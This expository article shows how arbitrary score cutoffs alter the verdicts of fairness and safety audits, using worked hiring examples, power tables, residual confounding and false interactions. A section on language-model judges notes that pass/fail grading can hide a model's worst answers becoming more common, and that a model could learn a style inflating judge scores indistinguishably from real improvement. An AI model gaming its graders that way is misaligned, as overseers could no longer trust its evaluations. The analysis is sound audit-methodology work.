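# How arbitrary cutoffs on model scores change the conclusions of safety and fairness audits

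## How an audit turns scores into a verdict

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system systematically evaluates it against criteria fixed in advance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the word in this sense and sorts auditors by whom they work for. A company may audit its own system or hire an outside firm, and a regulator, journalist or non-profit may audit it uninvited. A fairness audit checks whether a system treats one group of people worse than another, while a safety audit checks how often a system does something harmful or lets something harmful through.

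Many of these systems produce a score, such as a probability or a number from 0 to 100, rather than a yes or no. Auditors usually want to count things, such as people hired, faces wrongly matched or harmful answers, so they need a cutoff, the score above which a case counts as positive. Much of the literature calls this a threshold. Statisticians call turning a graded variable into two categories dichotomization.

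### The steps of an audit

The system first scores each case. The auditor then applies a cutoff that turns each score into a yes or a no, and counts the yeses. A fairness audit counts them separately for each group, and an audit that compares models counts them separately for each model. In safety tests of language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests to which a model's answer counts as harmful. Finally, the auditor compares the result with a pass line, the value it must meet, and announces a verdict.

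In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) carried out every step of an audit except the verdict, using the face recognition model FaceNet. The model scored the similarity of each pair of photographs, and pairs above the cutoff counted as the same person. Alsayed then calculated error rates for four groups based on the first letters of people's names, which have no demographic meaning and serve only to try out the method. At a cutoff of 0.50, which Alsayed describes as "a selected decision threshold", the model wrongly matched 5% of the different-person pairs in the first group and 10% in the last, a disparity of five percentage points. The numbers work better as an illustration than as measurements, because Alsayed reports an accuracy of 90% for the first group alongside error rates of 5% and 3%, which imply an accuracy of at least 95%.

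Cen and Alur write the verdict as an inequality. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the shares of two groups that a system selects, and let *η* be the largest gap that the auditor will tolerate. The system complies if |*r*₁ − *r*₂| − *η* ≤ 0. Their framework also lets an auditor reach a verdict without dichotomizing the scores. For example, the auditor can rate how toxic each of a model's outputs is and require that the worst rating be no higher than a pass line *η*.

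### An example with twenty applicants

In this invented example, a hiring tool scores ten applicants from group A and ten from group B on a scale of 0 to 100, and we also know which of them would do the job well.

| | Would do the job well | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 94, 88, 85, 72, 55 | 79, 64, 51, 38, 27 |
| Group B | 91, 76, 68, 61, 42 | 83, 58, 47, 33, 21 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the employer selects or, where the tool only gives scores, the share who score above the cutoff. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs audits of hiring tools in the city, gives a worked example in which an auditor uses past records from several employers. Together, the employers selected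 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

An audit can use the four-fifths rule, a convention of US employment law, as its pass line. Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To pass, each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, must be at least 0.8.

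If the cutoff is set at the median, the value that half the applicants exceed, the scores are divided by a median split. The median here is 62.5, midway between 61 and 64. Six members of group A and four of group B score above it, so the impact ratio for B is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the tool fails. Lowering the cutoff to 60 adds one more selected applicant, the member of B who scored 61. The ratio rises to 0.83 and the tool passes. At 57, the applicant who scored 58 is also selected, and the two groups have equal selection rates. The tool also passes if the cutoff is raised from the median to 65, because this excludes one member of A and makes the ratio exactly 0.80, which is not below four-fifths.

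| Cutoff | Selected, A and B | Impact ratio for B | Verdict | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | fail | 20% and 20% | 20% and 60% |
| 65 | 5 and 4 | 0.80 | pass | 20% and 20% | 20% and 40% |
| 62.5 (median) | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | fail | 40% and 20% | 20% and 40% |
| 60 | 6 and 5 | 0.83 | pass | 40% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| 57 | 6 and 6 | 1.00 | pass | 40% and 40% | 20% and 20% |
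| 50 | 8 and 6 | 0.75 | fail | 60% and 40% | 0% and 20% |

Nobody's score changes from row to row. Group A averages 65.3 points and group B 58.0 throughout.

The last two columns take into account whether applicants would do the job well. In this example, the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would not do the job well but score above the cutoff, out of all who would not do it well. The false negative rate is the share of capable applicants who score too low. With the cutoff at the median, the tool misses two of the five capable people in group B and one of the five in group A. An auditor who compared false negative rates would report that capable members of B are twice as likely to be missed. At a cutoff of 60 that difference is gone, and at 57 the groups are equal on every measure in the table.

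Raising the cutoff never increases the false positive rate and never decreases the false negative rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off at every possible cutoff, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, on the vertical. For all twenty applicants together, a cutoff at the median gives the point (0.3, 0.7) and a cutoff of 60 gives (0.3, 0.8). The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on any single cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen capable applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen incapable one. The capable applicant scores higher in 81 of the example's 100 such pairs (10 × 10), so the AUC is 0.81. It is 0.88 within group A (22 of 25 pairs) and 0.76 within group B (19 of 25).

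In practice, twenty people would be too few to support a conclusion. Under the EEOC's regulations, a gap wider than the four-fifths rule permits may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The gap at the median is far from significant. If the employer picked ten of the twenty people at random, the groups' selection rates would differ by at least this much about two times in three.

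The verdict would flip even with a much larger sample. Replacing each applicant with a hundred people who have the same score leaves every ratio in the table unchanged. A cutoff at the median then selects 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, and moving the cutoff to 60 still turns the fail into a pass. An auditor who looks only at the 0.8 threshold would accept that pass. A careful auditor might not, because under the same regulations a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

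### Where cutoffs come from

Some auditors take the cutoff from the sample. The median is the obvious choice, and New York City prescribes it for hiring tools that produce scores, but the top quarter or any other quantile works the same way. The auditor then doesn't need to know how anyone uses the tool, but the cutoff moves with the sample. If five very weak applicants join the twenty, the median drops to 55, and the people who scored 61 and 58 are now above it even though their scores haven't changed.

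Others use a fixed value, typically 0.5 for a probability or 50 on a scale up to 100. A cutoff of 50 lets through fourteen of the twenty applicants, and the tool fails with a ratio of 0.75.

A capacity limit fixes how many people or files are selected, and the cutoff is the lowest score among them. An employer with time for twelve interviews invites the twelve highest scorers, and a fraud team that can open 100 files opens the 100 with the highest scores. In the example, the impact ratio is 1 with twelve interviews and 0.60 with eight.

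An analyst can also search the data for the cutoff that performs best, often the one with the fewest errors. Among the twenty applicants, the cutoffs that select nine, eleven and thirteen people tie for the fewest errors, with five each. The best cutoff could easily be different in another sample of twenty.

The last source is the cost of errors. Suppose that the score *p* is a trustworthy probability that an applicant would do the job well, so that of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70% really would. Let a bad hire cost *F* and the loss of a good applicant cost *M*. Selecting a person with score *p* then costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and rejecting that person costs *pM*. Selection is cheaper when

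*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.5. The usual cutoff of 0.5 is therefore justified for anyone who can defend both that assumption and the assumption that the scores are trustworthy probabilities. Weighting the errors differently can move the best cutoff far from 0.5. The twenty applicants' scores are not probabilities, but we can count the errors directly. If an employer considers a bad hire three times as bad as losing a good applicant, the best policy is to take only the top four, three from A and one from B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. If the employer considers losing a good applicant three times as bad as a bad hire, the best policy is to take the top sixteen, eight from each group, and the ratio is 1.

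### When a cutoff is arbitrary

What people do with a cutoff matters more than where it came from. A decision cutoff is one that a system's users act on. The employer with twelve interview slots has one, and even if it is crude, the applicant in thirteenth place loses an interview because of it. An audit-only cutoff exists only in the auditor's calculations. A cutoff of 0.5 is a decision cutoff if the software rejects everyone below it, but an audit-only cutoff if recruiters just read down the list until they have enough names. US regulators already consider how a test is used. Under the EEOC's regulations, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify using it to rank people.

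A cutoff is arbitrary, then, when nobody acts on it and no argument about costs supports it. Both conditions are necessary, because an audit at a cutoff that follows from costs describes a policy the employer has reason to consider, even if the employer doesn't use that cutoff today. A median split meets both conditions when recruiters use the scores in some other way.

The pass line is also a cutoff, but it applies to the final statistic, not to individual scores. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 would let the tool in the example pass with the score cutoff at the median, even though no applicant would move across that cutoff. Some audits have no pass line. New York City's rules require employers to publish their impact ratios but set no minimum, so readers have to choose their own.

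A pass line can also lose its legal basis, as is now happening to the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines containing the rule were unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The opinion noted that the guidelines were still in effect and allowed that statistics could be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026 and was projected to take effect in January 2027, without affecting other agencies' use of the guidelines.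 An auditor still has to choose a cutoff on the scores, whatever the pass line is.

When the audit-only cutoff differs from the decision cutoff, an audit can understate or overstate a disparity. Suppose an auditor sets the cutoff at the median score of the twenty applicants and reports an impact ratio of 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top four, the true ratio is 0.33, and the report makes the disparity look half as bad as it is. If the employer interviews the top twelve, the groups are selected at the same rate, and the auditor has failed the tool for a disparity that is absent from the employer's decisions.

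Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The test's statistical power is the probability of detecting a violation that exists, and a Type I error is declaring a violation where there is none. Missed and false violations are mistakes about the system, whereas the false negatives and false positives in the table are mistakes about applicants. Dichotomization may make auditors miss violations, declare violations that don't exist, or both.

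## How dichotomization makes real differences harder to detect

With the cutoff at the median of the twenty applicants' scores, the applicants who scored 64 and 94 both count as a yes, while the one who scored 61 counts as a no. The auditor discards the thirty-point difference between 64 and 94 but keeps the three-point difference between 61 and 64. Losing that information makes it harder to tell a real difference between groups from chance. For scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a formula gives the size of the loss.

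### Why a cutoff weakens a relationship

Let *X* be a normally distributed score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *D* equal 1 for everyone above a cutoff *z* and 0 for everyone else, and let *p* be the share of people above it. The standard deviation of *D* is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance of *X* and *D* is the average of *X* when everyone below the cutoff counts as zero, and for a normal variable this equals φ(*z*), the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the score and its dichotomized version:

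φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Let *Y* be any other variable that equals a multiple of the score *X* plus unrelated noise. *D* depends only on *X*, so it is also unrelated to the noise. If the correlation between *X* and *Y* is *r*, the correlation between *D* and *Y* is *r* times the same factor.

With a cutoff at the median, φ(*z*) is 0.399 and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.80. If only the top 10% exceed the cutoff, the factor is 0.1755/0.3, or 0.585. The sample needed to detect a weak correlation grows roughly as 1/*r*², so the auditor effectively keeps a share of the sample equal to the factor squared, or 64% at the median and 34% at the top 10%. The loss is greater in the tail because nine-tenths of the people share a category, and the auditor can't tell the lowest scorers from those who just missed the cutoff.

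### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which is 3 points if the standard deviation is 15. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, using the full scores, needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. Dividing 393 by the share of the sample that survives the cutoff gives the numbers for a dichotomized audit.

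| What the auditor compares | Effective sample | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 393 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 100% | 393 | 80% |
| Share above the median | 64% | 617 | 61% |
| Share in the top 25% | 54% | 729 | 54% |
| Share in the top 10% | 34% | 1,147 | 37% |

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they decide whether to compare patients' average improvement or the share who improve by more than some threshold. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* gives the sample sizes needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power. Comparing means takes 526 patients per group, and comparing shares takes about 60% more, even with the threshold in the best place, midway between the two means.

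An auditor with 393 people per group and a cutoff at the median will therefore miss a real disparity in 39 of 100 such audits and report "no significant disparity". With a cutoff at the top 10%, the auditor will miss it in 63 of 100. The report may describe the test accurately, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the groups are treated alike. Publishing a confidence interval, or the smallest difference that the audit could reliably have detected, would help.

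An audit that uses a pass line without a significance test also loses this information. In the example, about 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the true impact ratio is 0.85. With 100 people per group, chance could easily produce an observed ratio from 0.65 to 1.13, so the tool might fail the four-fifths rule or appear to favor the other group.

Real audits are often far too small to detect real differences between groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits of clinical risk models, simulated the power to detect a gap of 0.05 between groups on a measure based on error rates. The power was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

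*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a subgroup of a few people may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity is. For example, if a system rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in sixteen, or 6%, so even the most extreme result possible would not be significant at the 5% level.

An audit this small can still miss real differences even if it keeps the full scores. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) studied ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which doesn't depend on any one cutoff. It warns researchers who find a small value to check their test's power before concluding that a model is unbiased. In research on higher education, where test sets rarely exceed 2,000 students, differences in power could explain why some studies find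 bias and others don't.

When a cutoff determines decisions, the auditor needs to know the selection rate, which a comparison of average scores doesn't provide. But the auditor can still use the full scores to estimate the share above the cutoff more precisely, as some medical statisticians do. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, describe a method that keeps the yes-or-no definition of a successful treatment but uses the measurements behind it. This increases statistical power as much as making the sample more than 30% larger. Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, propose a similar approach for drug safety, where researchers regularly reduce blood tests and other measurements to "normal" or "abnormal", which makes them less likely to detect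 harm from a drug. These methods rely on assumptions about how the scores are distributed, which an auditor would have to check.

### The loss in psychology and medicine

Psychologists have known for decades that dichotomization makes real differences harder to detect. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered a correlation of 0.30 in a sample of 80. Splitting one variable at the mean reduced the power to detect the correlation from 78% to 57%, which Cohen called "virtually a coin toss". A researcher with the original scores would have needed only 50 people for the same power, so the split was equivalent to discarding 30 people. A cutoff one standard deviation above the mean was equivalent to discarding about 55% of the sample.

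Real scores are never exactly normal, and Cohen estimated that the factors could be 1% to 15% higher in practice, which would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002), MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues drew a sample of 50 cases from a simulated population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation in the sample was 0.30 and statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). When they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15). When they split both variables, it fell to 0.06.

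Fairness audits often split both variables. A false positive rate compares a yes-or-no prediction with a yes-or-no outcome, and the outcome may itself be a dichotomized rating, such as one of job performance. Cohen assumed that a second split at the mean multiplies the correlation by 0.80 again. MacCallum and colleagues corrected this, showing that a correlation of *r* becomes (2/π) arcsin *r*. The two methods give nearly the same answer for weak correlations. A correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.26 under either, which is equivalent to losing more than half the sample.

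MacCallum and colleagues also found that psychologists had split variables in 110 of 958 articles published in three leading journals from 1998 to 2000, and had given a reason in only 22 of those 110. Some researchers had defended splitting to them on the grounds that it makes the test stricter, so a significant result is more impressive. They replied that by this reasoning researchers should also prefer small samples and unreliable measurements. They added that splits don't always make a test stricter and can even create false effects. The defense is weaker still in an audit, because a stricter test is less likely to detect a disparity, which favors the company under audit.

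MacCallum and colleagues calculated that a median split makes a measure less reliable, which counts against another defense of splitting, that the fine detail of a crude score is mostly noise and only "high" and "low" can be trusted. A measure with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects real differences, had a reliability of only 0.50 to 0.60 after the split, depending on how reliability was defined. Researchers also can't justify a split by showing that it made their result stronger, because this can happen purely by chance. In simulated samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30, the correlation rose after the split 24% of the time.

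*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) compares two models of prognosis in patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. One model used the level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and the other used only whether that level was above the median. The model with the actual levels explained 31% more of the variability in the data.

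The loss can be larger than the formula predicts if the relationship isn't a straight line. In *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023) tested 612 people on health literacy and on how accurately they read nutrition labels. Health literacy explained 8.8% of the variance in accuracy. When the researchers split people into those who scored 7 or more out of 9 and those who scored lower, it explained 2.0%, while the formula would have predicted about 5%. This is probably because accuracy rose with health literacy only up to a score of about 5, then leveled off and fell slightly at the top. Two categories can't show that curve, and the cutoff lay in its flat part.

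The group variable can also lose information. Cost, Unternaehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Checking assumptions*, simulated traits related to sex and gender, such as hormone levels, and replaced each one with a male/female label. For traits on which men and women differ little, the label put 25% to 48% of people on the wrong side, and power fell by 30% to 80%. To detect an interaction, in which the trait changes the effect of something else, a study with the label needed between 26% and 67% more people. (Cost and colleagues give 21% to 40%, but they express the extra people as a share of the larger sample.)

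These losses can exceed those of a median split because the label is only loosely related to the trait. They occur when a label stands in for something graded, as when an auditor of a face recognition system records skin tone as light or dark. They don't occur in an audit of whether an employer treats men and women differently, because the category itself is of interest.

### Pass/fail verdicts from language-model judges

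A larger sample can make up for the loss of power, but it cannot recover the other information that dichotomization discards. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied language models used as judges to grade another model's answers. Developers often reduce these grades to pass or fail and use them as rewards in training.

Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the scores are normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share of answers that pass a cutoff *τ* depends only on (*μ* − *τ*)/*σ*. With a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a cutoff of 50, 84% of answers pass. If every score's distance from the cutoff doubles, the mean becomes 70 and the standard deviation 20, but no score crosses 50, so 84% still pass. The passing answers have become better and the failing ones worse, but someone who sees only the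 verdicts can't detect the change, however many answers they collect.

A second cutoff reveals the change. If the judge also reports which answers score below 30, a safety auditor sees their share rise from 0.1% to 2.3%. This could be the most important fact about the model, because the worst answers have become about seventeen times as common. Cole proves that under the normal model, two fixed cutoffs (three grades) are enough to rule out any such stretching.

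To test this, Cole had a judge grade a small model's answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria, marking each as fully, partially or not met. Cole then fitted a statistical model to the grades and used it to simulate stretching the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases (seven criteria in each of two subjects), the three-grade results changed but the pass/fail verdicts stayed the same. With 1,024 answers, a test detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. These rates are an upper limit on what a real auditor could achieve, because the test used the exact distributions, which an auditor would have to estimate.

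If a model learns a style that makes its answers look better on every criterion, in proportion to how strongly each criterion responds to real quality, its scores look exactly like those of a model that has improved, and neither a third grade nor any finer scale can distinguish the two. In an artificial example, Cole built two identical sets of grades, although the predicted accuracy of the answers behind them differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key, would reveal the difference. Cole also searched for models whose style has exactly this effect and found none, so the danger may be mostly theoretical. The statistical model fitted mathematics and science approximately but failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

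Extra grades also recover some of the lost power. For a normal score divided into equal groups, the effective sample size is 64% of the actual size with two groups, 79% with three, 86% with four and 90% with five. Altman and Royston likewise note that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

The argument for pass/fail grading is that judges apply it more consistently, but two grades are also easier to match by chance. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compared language models' grades with people's. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad. However, if all grades were equally common, guessing would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three, so the models would beat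 guessing by roughly 0.2 in both cases.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that people and language models agreed best overall when grading on a scale from 0 to 5. It seems sensible to grade on a scale with several levels and merge levels later if necessary, because an auditor who has only passes and fails can't recover the finer grades.

### When a cutoff costs little or even helps

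The formula assumes normally distributed scores. More generally, if two groups' scores have the same shape but one group's are slightly higher, dichotomizing at the median leaves an effective sample of 4*f*²*σ*² times the original, where *f* is the height of the distribution at the median and *σ* is its standard deviation. This is 0.64 for a normal distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, it is 2, so a median split needs half as many people as a comparison of averages. A few extreme scores can distort an average, but after dichotomization a score far above the cutoff counts the same as one just above it, which also protects the audit from gross errors in the data.

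Auditors who worry about extreme scores can replace the scores with their ranks, which is safer than dichotomizing them. According to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a rank test is about 95.5% as efficient as a comparison of averages when the scores are normal, whereas a test that uses only the signs of differences is about 64% as efficient. Ranks also do well when the scores have heavy tails, though a median split does slightly better if the scores follow a Laplace distribution.

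*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) allows dichotomization for highly skewed variables and for nonlinear relationships. The second exception is hard to accept as a general rule. A cutoff would have hidden the curve that Morera and colleagues found, and Cohen recommends fitting a curve to the full scores instead.

A cutoff loses nothing if the outcome jumps at that point. Evans (2024), in *Dichotomisation (1)*, gives the example of a thermostat. To know whether the heating is on, we only need to know whether the room is colder than the switching temperature. But if we divide temperatures at some other value, the relationship looks much weaker than it is. The same is true of a population made up of two distinct types, where the cutoff has to fall at the boundary between them. MacCallum and colleagues would accept such a cutoff only if a statistical analysis had shown that the types exist and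 where the boundary lies, and a median split would be right only if each type made up half the sample.

A related case is a count with many zeros, such as the number of cigarettes people smoke per day. Splitting such data into zero and nonzero values erases the difference between light and heavy smokers, as MacCallum and colleagues note. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), a study of disease mapping, claims that this split loses no information, which can be true if the question is only who smokes.

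One exception is a score that is reliable only at one end. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, studied a 0-to-10 rating of how well patients with bipolar disorder respond to lithium. Psychiatrists usually count a score of 7 or more as a response. The study compared 59 raters' scores for twelve written cases with an expert consensus. Raters agreed well about excellent responders and much less about everyone else, perhaps because 2,159 combinations of answers lead to a score of 3 or less and only 79 lead to 7 or more.

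The researchers measured how much information the ratings carried about the consensus scores. The yes-or-no version carried more only after they added noise equivalent to about 28 random ratings for each true score. They argue that this noise is realistic because the raters were specialists, and ordinary clinicians would disagree more. The comparison also favors the cutoff, since the yes-or-no ratings had to match only a yes-or-no version of the consensus.

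Their simulations are stronger evidence. When scores were accurate only near one end of the scale, a cutoff toward that end gave more power than either the full scores or a median split. The full scores gave the most power when they were equally reliable across the scale, as Cohen would have predicted.

Something similar could happen with a language-model judge that reliably recognizes blatantly harmful answers but scores borderline ones almost at random. A high cutoff would then discard mostly noise. The auditor can check for this by having several judges score the same answers and seeing whether they disagree mostly at one end of the scale.

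## How dichotomization creates effects that are not there

If two groups' scores have the same distribution, the same share of each group lies above any cutoff. A single cutoff fixed in advance therefore can't create a disparity between them, except by chance. False effects arise when an auditor takes a third variable into account, such as applicants' qualifications, or tries many cutoffs and reports only one. A larger sample makes up for lost power but makes most of these false effects look more certain.

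### Splitting two correlated predictors

Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants only on a skills test. An auditor suspects that it also penalizes career breaks, so the auditor records how many years each applicant has worked without interruption. Applicants with long unbroken careers tend to do better on the test. To separate the two influences, the auditor splits applicants into high and low on each measure and compares the average scores of the four groups.

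The auditor may well conclude that the tool gives higher scores for unbroken careers, even though it does not use career history. Among applicants with "high" test results, those with long careers have higher results on average than the others, so the tool gives them higher scores. The auditor has discarded the exact test results and so attributes the difference to careers.

Maxwell and Delaney showed in 1993 that splitting two correlated predictors can greatly increase the rate of Type I errors. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, worked out what happens when researchers split only one. They measured the false effect by the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for a third. For careers (*C*) and scores (*S*), adjusting for test results (*T*), it is

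(*r*<sub>CS</sub> − *r*<sub>CT</sub> *r*<sub>TS</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>CT</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>TS</sub>²)).

Suppose test results have a correlation of 0.7 with scores and 0.5 with careers, and careers have a correlation of 0.35 with scores, as in one of Maxwell and Delaney's numerical examples. The partial correlation between careers and scores, controlling for test results, is zero because its numerator is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.7. Median splits shrink the three correlations by different amounts, so the two terms in the numerator may no longer cancel.

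| What the auditor splits | Partial correlation between careers and scores |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Careers only | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 |
| Test results only | 0.17 |

Splitting only the test results does the most harm, because the full career measure then carries some of the information about test results that the auditor discarded, while splitting only careers does none. An auditor therefore needs to keep the full detail of whatever the tool uses, or of everything if they don't know what it uses. With 400 applicants, a partial correlation of 0.17 would be significant at the 5% level about nine times in ten.

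In a letter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea* (2015), the psychologist Gary McClelland gives a formula for the case where both predictors are split in two. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.5 and true effects *b*₁ and *b*₂, the estimated effects are proportional to (5*b*₁ + *b*₂)/6 and (*b*₁ + 5*b*₂)/6. If one predictor has no true effect, its estimated effect is therefore a fifth of the other predictor's estimated effect.

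Some researchers drop the middle third on each predictor and compare the top and bottom thirds. McClelland simulated this with one predictor whose true effect was 1 and another whose true effect was 0, and obtained estimates of 0.96 and 0.11. The false effect is smaller than with median splits but still present.

### Adjusting for a dichotomized qualification

In most fairness audits, one of the two predictors is group membership, which is usually already a category. The other is often a confounder, a variable related to both the group and the score. If one group is better qualified on average, a gap in scores doesn't show that a tool is biased, so the auditor compares equally qualified people. This comparison fails if the auditor records qualification only as yes or no.

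Suppose a tool's score equals the applicant's qualification, measured in standard deviations. Qualification follows a normal distribution in both groups, with an average of 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B. An auditor calls everyone above the overall median of 0 "qualified" and compares the two groups' scores within each half.

| | Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
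| Everyone | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.500 |
| "Qualified" | 0.896 | 0.714 | 0.182 |
| "Unqualified" | −0.714 | −0.896 | 0.182 |

In a group with mean *μ*, the people above 0 have an average of *μ* + φ(*μ*)/Φ(*μ*), where Φ(*μ*) is the share of the group above 0. This average is 0.25 + 0.3867/0.5987 ≈ 0.896 for group A and −0.25 + 0.3867/0.4013 ≈ 0.714 for group B. The qualified members of A therefore have higher scores on average than those of B. An auditor who believes the qualified members of both groups are equally qualified will read the gap of 0.18 as bias, although the tool gives the same score to any two people with the same qualification.

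The remaining gap is 36% of the original. A median split preserves 64% of the variance, as McClelland notes in East Carolina University's *Dichotomizing Continuous Variables*. The other 36% lies within the halves, where the auditor has made no adjustment. Statisticians call the result residual confounding.

Collecting more data makes a false finding of bias more likely. If the auditor averages the gap over the two halves and tests it at the 5% level, they will wrongly find bias 32% of the time with 50 people per group, 56% with 100, 85% with 200 and 99% with 400. Random noise in the scores would lower these rates, but they would still approach 100% as the sample grew. In 2004, Austin and Brunner described the same inflation of Type I errors in logistic regression. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei list residual confounding and lost power among the main drawbacks of splitting a variable in *Dichotomizing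 continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006).

Residual confounding can also hide real bias. If the tool in the example added 0.18 to the score of everyone in group B, the gap within each half would vanish and the auditor would find no bias.

Comparisons of error rates have the same problem if "would do the job well" is itself a dichotomized rating. If the tool in the example selects everyone above 0.5, and everyone above 0 counts as capable, it rejects 33% of the capable people in group A and 44% of those in group B, because a larger share of B's capable members are just above 0. Some people would consider this gap unfair in itself, but it isn't evidence that the tool treats equally capable people differently.

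Extra categories help, as they do with lost power. With five equal groups, only about 10% of the original gap remains. In this example, a regression on the full measure removes the whole gap. In practice, some confounding would remain because grades and years of experience measure qualification imperfectly.

### False interactions

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another, as when good grades help one group of applicants more than another. Thoresen (2019), in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, gives an example with disease rates that can be adapted to job interviews. In the adapted version, an employer interviews 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of applicants at four successive grades, regardless of group. The first group has 400, 300, 200 and 100 applicants at these grades, and the second has 100, 200, 300 and 400.

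Suppose an auditor merges the two lower grades into one category and the two upper grades into another. In the first group, 7.1% of applicants with low grades and 16.7% of those with high grades get interviews, a ratio of 2.33. In the second group, the figures are 8.3% and 17.9%, a ratio of 2.14. The employer appears to value good grades less in the second group, but only because the two groups' grades are distributed differently within the merged categories.

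Thoresen also analyzed two normally distributed variables that each affect an outcome but do not interact. Splitting both at the same cutoff creates a false interaction unless the variables are uncorrelated, the cutoff is the median, or the two effects exactly cancel. Maxwell and Delaney had found that even median splits of correlated variables create false interactions when one of the variables has a curved relationship with the outcome.

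The false interaction can be large. In Thoresen's simulations with a cutoff at the 80th percentile and a correlation of 0.7, being in the top fifth on one variable appeared to reduce the effect of the other by about a third. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction was 12%. The false interaction had the opposite sign for a highly skewed distribution, so an auditor can't assume the direction of the error. Each simulated sample had 10,000 cases, and Thoresen notes that such interactions reach significance only with large samples or strong effects.

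Thoresen's examples from real data are less convincing. One uses health records of 132,150 Norwegians, 2,542 of whom died of heart attacks. With body mass index (BMI) split at 30 and systolic blood pressure at 140, obesity multiplied the odds of death by 2.25 among people with normal blood pressure and by 1.49 among those with high blood pressure. Some of this interaction was there before the split. In the unsplit data, the published coefficients show that the effect of one BMI point on the log odds of death falls from about 0.08 at a blood pressure of 120 to 0.04 at 160, though Thoresen considers this interaction too small to matter.

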